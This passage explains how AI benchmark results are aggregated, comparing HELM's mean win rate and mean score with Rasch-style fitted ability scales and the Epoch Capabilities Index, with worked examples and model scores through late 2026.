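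However, the best MMLU score in the report's HELM table is only 0.74. HELM Lite used five of MMLU's 57 subjects and its own prompts, and its comparison set did not include Gemini Ultra. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that some Lite scores were lower than those the developers published, but they couldn't say exactly why because developers often keep their prompts private. One possible reason is that developers raise their scores with extra techniques, such as combining several answers to the same question. HELM avoids these techniques to treat all models alike.

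The 2024 report also uses mean win rate for image generators. HEIM, a HELM leaderboard for text-to-image models, includes human ratings of how well each picture matches its description. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 led on this measure with a mean win rate of 0.94, ahead of Dreamlike Photoreal v2.0 with 0.75. A table in the same section lists the 0.94 under the heading "Score", which the chapter's language section also uses for actual test results, such as the 0.93 on GSM8K.

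A footnote in the HELM section identifies the data as Lite v1.0.0, so readers can trace GPT-4's mean win rate of 0.96 to the set of models it was compared with. The links in the text lead to the latest version of the leaderboard, where GPT-4 may have a different figure. Readers could mistake the difference for a correction or a change in the model.

### HELM Safety and the 2025 report

The table of contents for the 2025 report's technical chapter lists no general HELM leaderboard, but the chapter on responsible AI covers HELM Safety. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) explains that the leaderboard was created because developers had no standard for reporting safety results, whereas they already reported fairly standardized capability results on benchmarks such as HELM Lite.

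The first release of HELM Safety compared 24 models on five tests. According to systems-analysis.ru, the tests cover risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination, and one also checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. The leaderboard scales scores so that a higher number generally means less measured risk. A model could improve on HELM Safety without answering more mathematics or medical questions correctly, so these scores do not continue the 2024 report's chart of mean win rates.

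## Mean scores and fitted ability scales as alternatives

Stanford CRFM replaced mean win rate with mean score when it launched HELM Capabilities in March 2025. It explained that mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, and that a small change in a scenario score can invert ranks. Both problems come from counting wins, which mean score doesn't do.

A mean score on Capabilities is the average of five numbers. Four of them already lie between 0 and 1, and CRFM rescales the fifth, the average WildBench rating w, from its range of 1 to 10:

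mean score = [MMLU-Pro + GPQA + IFEval + Omni-MATH + (w − 1)/9] ÷ 5

For example, a model might score 0.70, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.40 on the first four scenarios and have an average WildBench rating of 8.2. The rating is rescaled to 0.80, which gives a mean score of 0.64.

No other model appears in this formula, so adding a model can't change an older model's mean score or reverse the order of two others. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because it covers methods that use only rankings, and an average also uses the size of each score. Small score changes also affect the results less, though they can still reverse the order of closely ranked models. Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.005 at launch, and a drop of 0.025 in its score on any one scenario would have erased that lead.

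### What an average leaves open

Scores on the same range can still mean different things. Raising the average WildBench rating by one point adds 0.022 to the mean score, the same increase as getting 111 more answers right out of 1,000 on MMLU-Pro. There is no obvious reason to treat those two improvements as equal.

Weighting the scenarios equally is also a choice. Each counts for a fifth of the mean score regardless of size, so one of GPQA's 448 questions affects the mean more than twice as much as one of MMLU-Pro's 1,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first mainly because of its score on Omni-MATH, which tests olympiad mathematics, but its five scenario scores added up to only about 0.025 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. If its lead on Omni-MATH was larger than that, Claude would have ranked above it without that scenario. Stanford CRFM also found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did surprisingly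 poorly on Omni-MATH, which lowered their overall ranks. Someone choosing a model to answer customers' emails might reasonably give Omni-MATH no weight.

CRFM's long-context leaderboard of September 2025, which tests models on very long documents, shows how tests with widely spread scores can dominate an average. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite beat Amazon's Nova Premier on three of the five tests, but Nova Premier has the higher mean score, 0.500 to 0.497. Two of Flash Lite's wins were by just 0.018, on a summarization test and a retrieval test where every model scored below 0.26. Nova Premier's two wins were by 0.04 and 0.07, on question-answering tests with much wider ranges. Going from the worst model's score to the best on the summarization test would raise a model's mean by only 0.013, compared with 0.07 on one of the question-answering tests.

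Mean scores also rise little once models are near the maximum on a scenario. GPT-4 scored 0.96 on OpenBookQA in 2023, so all later progress on that scenario could add at most 0.004 to a ten-scenario average. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 also changes the average as much as a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second removes ten of every eleven remaining errors.

Finally, mean scores from different leaderboards are not comparable, even when the tests have the same names, because scores depend on the test conditions. Stanford CRFM compared its MMLU-Pro results with those on the test's own leaderboard. On HELM, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat DeepSeek v3 by 0.729 to 0.688, but on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard DeepSeek v3 won by 0.759 to 0.703. Replacing DeepSeek v3's HELM result with the higher one would raise its mean score on HELM Capabilities from 0.665 to 0.679, the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash's published score.

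### The Rasch model

An average also can't compare a model that took an easy test with one that took a hard test, which matters when measuring progress over several years. Educational testers developed item response theory to deal with the same problem among students who sat different exams. The theory estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one common scale.

Its simplest version is the Rasch model. If θ is a model's ability and z is a question's difficulty, then

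probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

Suppose one language model scores 88% on questions of difficulty −1.5, and another scores 50% on questions of difficulty 1.5. The first has the higher mean score, but the second is the stronger model on a fitted ability scale. A model that scores 88% has an ability about 2 above the difficulty of its questions, so the first model's ability is about 0.5. A model that scores 50% has an ability equal to the difficulty of its questions, so the second model's ability is 1.5.

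Researchers first calibrate the scale by collecting many models' answers to many questions and finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain them. They then use those difficulties to score new models. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers often set it by assuming that the abilities in the calibration group average 0. If they recalibrated from scratch with a stronger group, the zero point would represent a higher ability, much as the average mean win rate stays at 0.5 however good the models become. They can avoid this by keeping the old difficulties or tying the new scale to the old one.

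The Rasch model is useful when models answer different questions, but it adds little to the average score when they all answer the same ones. On CivilComments, the toxic-comment scenario from Classic, Stanford CRFM reports that Rasch ability and average score have a correlation of 0.99 and rank the models identically.

### A test on HELM's data

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied the Rasch model to results from five HELM leaderboards, including Classic and Lite. CRFM's June 2025 summary of the study reports 183 models, 22 datasets and over 78,000 questions, while a version of the paper reports 172 models, 22 datasets and 217,268 questions. The team fitted the Rasch model to a random 80% of the answers and used it to predict the other 20%.

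Truong and colleagues measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.85 on the answers used for fitting and 0.83 on the hidden ones, so the predictions generalized beyond the fitted data. But they found that much of the predictive power came from the estimates of question difficulty, and less from the estimates of model ability, so the AUC of 0.83 is weaker evidence for the ability estimates than it appears.

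Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to comparing models across tests. They left one model out of the calibration and scored it on 100 small sets of questions from each dataset, half of them easy and half hard. The Rasch estimates stayed consistent with the model's ability on the full dataset. The average scores were often far from it because they varied with the difficulty of the questions.

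These results do not show that the scale holds over time, because the hidden answers came from the same models and questions as the visible ones. If a later model has seen a question in training, the question will be easier for that model than its recorded difficulty implies, and the model's estimated ability will be too high. The team also used training compute to predict the abilities of models left out of the fit, with an AUC of 0.82 on new questions, but those models were not necessarily newer than the ones in the fit. The Rasch model also does not account for prompting, so a model that does better because it can write out its reasoning gets a higher ability estimate, just as if the model itself had improved.

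The study does follow one product, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, through several versions on a safety test called AIR-Bench. The estimates were −0.63 for version 0125, 0.79 for 0301, 0.99 for 0613 and 0.02 for 1106. Truong and colleagues took 0125 to mean January 2023 and described an improvement followed by a decline. OpenAI released that version in January 2024, so it belongs at the end of the series, and the decline was longer and deeper than they reported.

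CRFM has published the question difficulties for all 22 datasets and added the method to HELM's software. A researcher can use the difficulties to place a new model on the old scale by picking questions it has about an even chance of answering correctly. In simulations, this cut the number of questions needed by 53% on average.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links different tests

The research group Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole tests instead of single questions. Its *Overview* says the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 tests into one scale of general capability. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and its researchers collaborated with Epoch AI on it.

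Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope, which the Rasch model lacks. A steep slope means scores climb quickly once models reach the test's difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

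Models that have been scored on more than one test link those tests together. Suppose that three tests, X, Y and Z, all have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on X and 27% on Y, so Y is 10 points harder than X. A new model scores 73% on Y and 50% on Z, which puts it 10 points above Y and level with Z. The new model is therefore 20 points above the old one, even though it wasn't tested on X or the old one on Z. Real scores are less consistent than this, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and publishes a range of plausible values for each model. HELM's general leaderboards would be hard to join this way from their launch results alone, because Capabilities has no such links to the other two.

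The raw scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, since a score near either end gives little information about the model's ability. The scale has no maximum, but measuring the best models still requires tests they haven't saturated.

A fitted ability scale assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and that a test is equally hard for all models of the same ability. Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra don't fit these assumptions well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it first overall with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167.

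Faults in the underlying scores also affect the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results or train their models to do well on particular tests. It runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which helps more with selective reporting than with training for the tests. Differences in prompting remain, and Epoch AI lists better like-for-like comparison among the improvements still needed.

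Epoch AI calls the scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is its most doubtful claim, because the equal spacing comes from the choice of curve. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale without changing the order of the models, so an apparent speed-up in progress might depend on which curve was used.

### The index in late 2026

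On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Less than a week later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. In September, Epoch AI had found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A 14-point gain can take a model from 19% to 81% on ARC-AGI, but at most from 36% to 64% on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

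Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a profile of an Anthropic model from November 2025, shows why a fitted ability scale measures progress better than a win rate. The model ranked 2nd of 148 at its release and later 61st of 240, so its win rate on this single ranking fell from 99% to 75%. Its score of 152 didn't have to fall as stronger models arrived, and the 22 points between that score and Claude Fable 5.2's are an estimate of how far Anthropic's models advanced in a year.

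Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift a little even if its own results haven't changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the November newsletter. New test results or the recalculation could have caused the three-point change, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the earlier rate. Small gaps between scores published at different times therefore mean little.

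A high score also doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

### The three measures compared

| | Mean win rate | Mean score | Fitted scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The same scenarios for every model | The same scenarios and test conditions for every model, with scores from 0 to 1 | Enough shared models or tests to link the results, and a statistical model |
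| Effect of a new model on older figures | Can raise or lower them and reverse ranks | None | Small shifts when researchers refit the scale |
| Treatment of a narrow lead | Counts as a full win | Counts by its size | Counts by its size, adjusted for the difficulty of the test |
| Where it fails | Comparing models over time, or separating close scores | Comparing different tests, or models near the ceiling | Uneven abilities, scores from mismatched conditions, or too few links |
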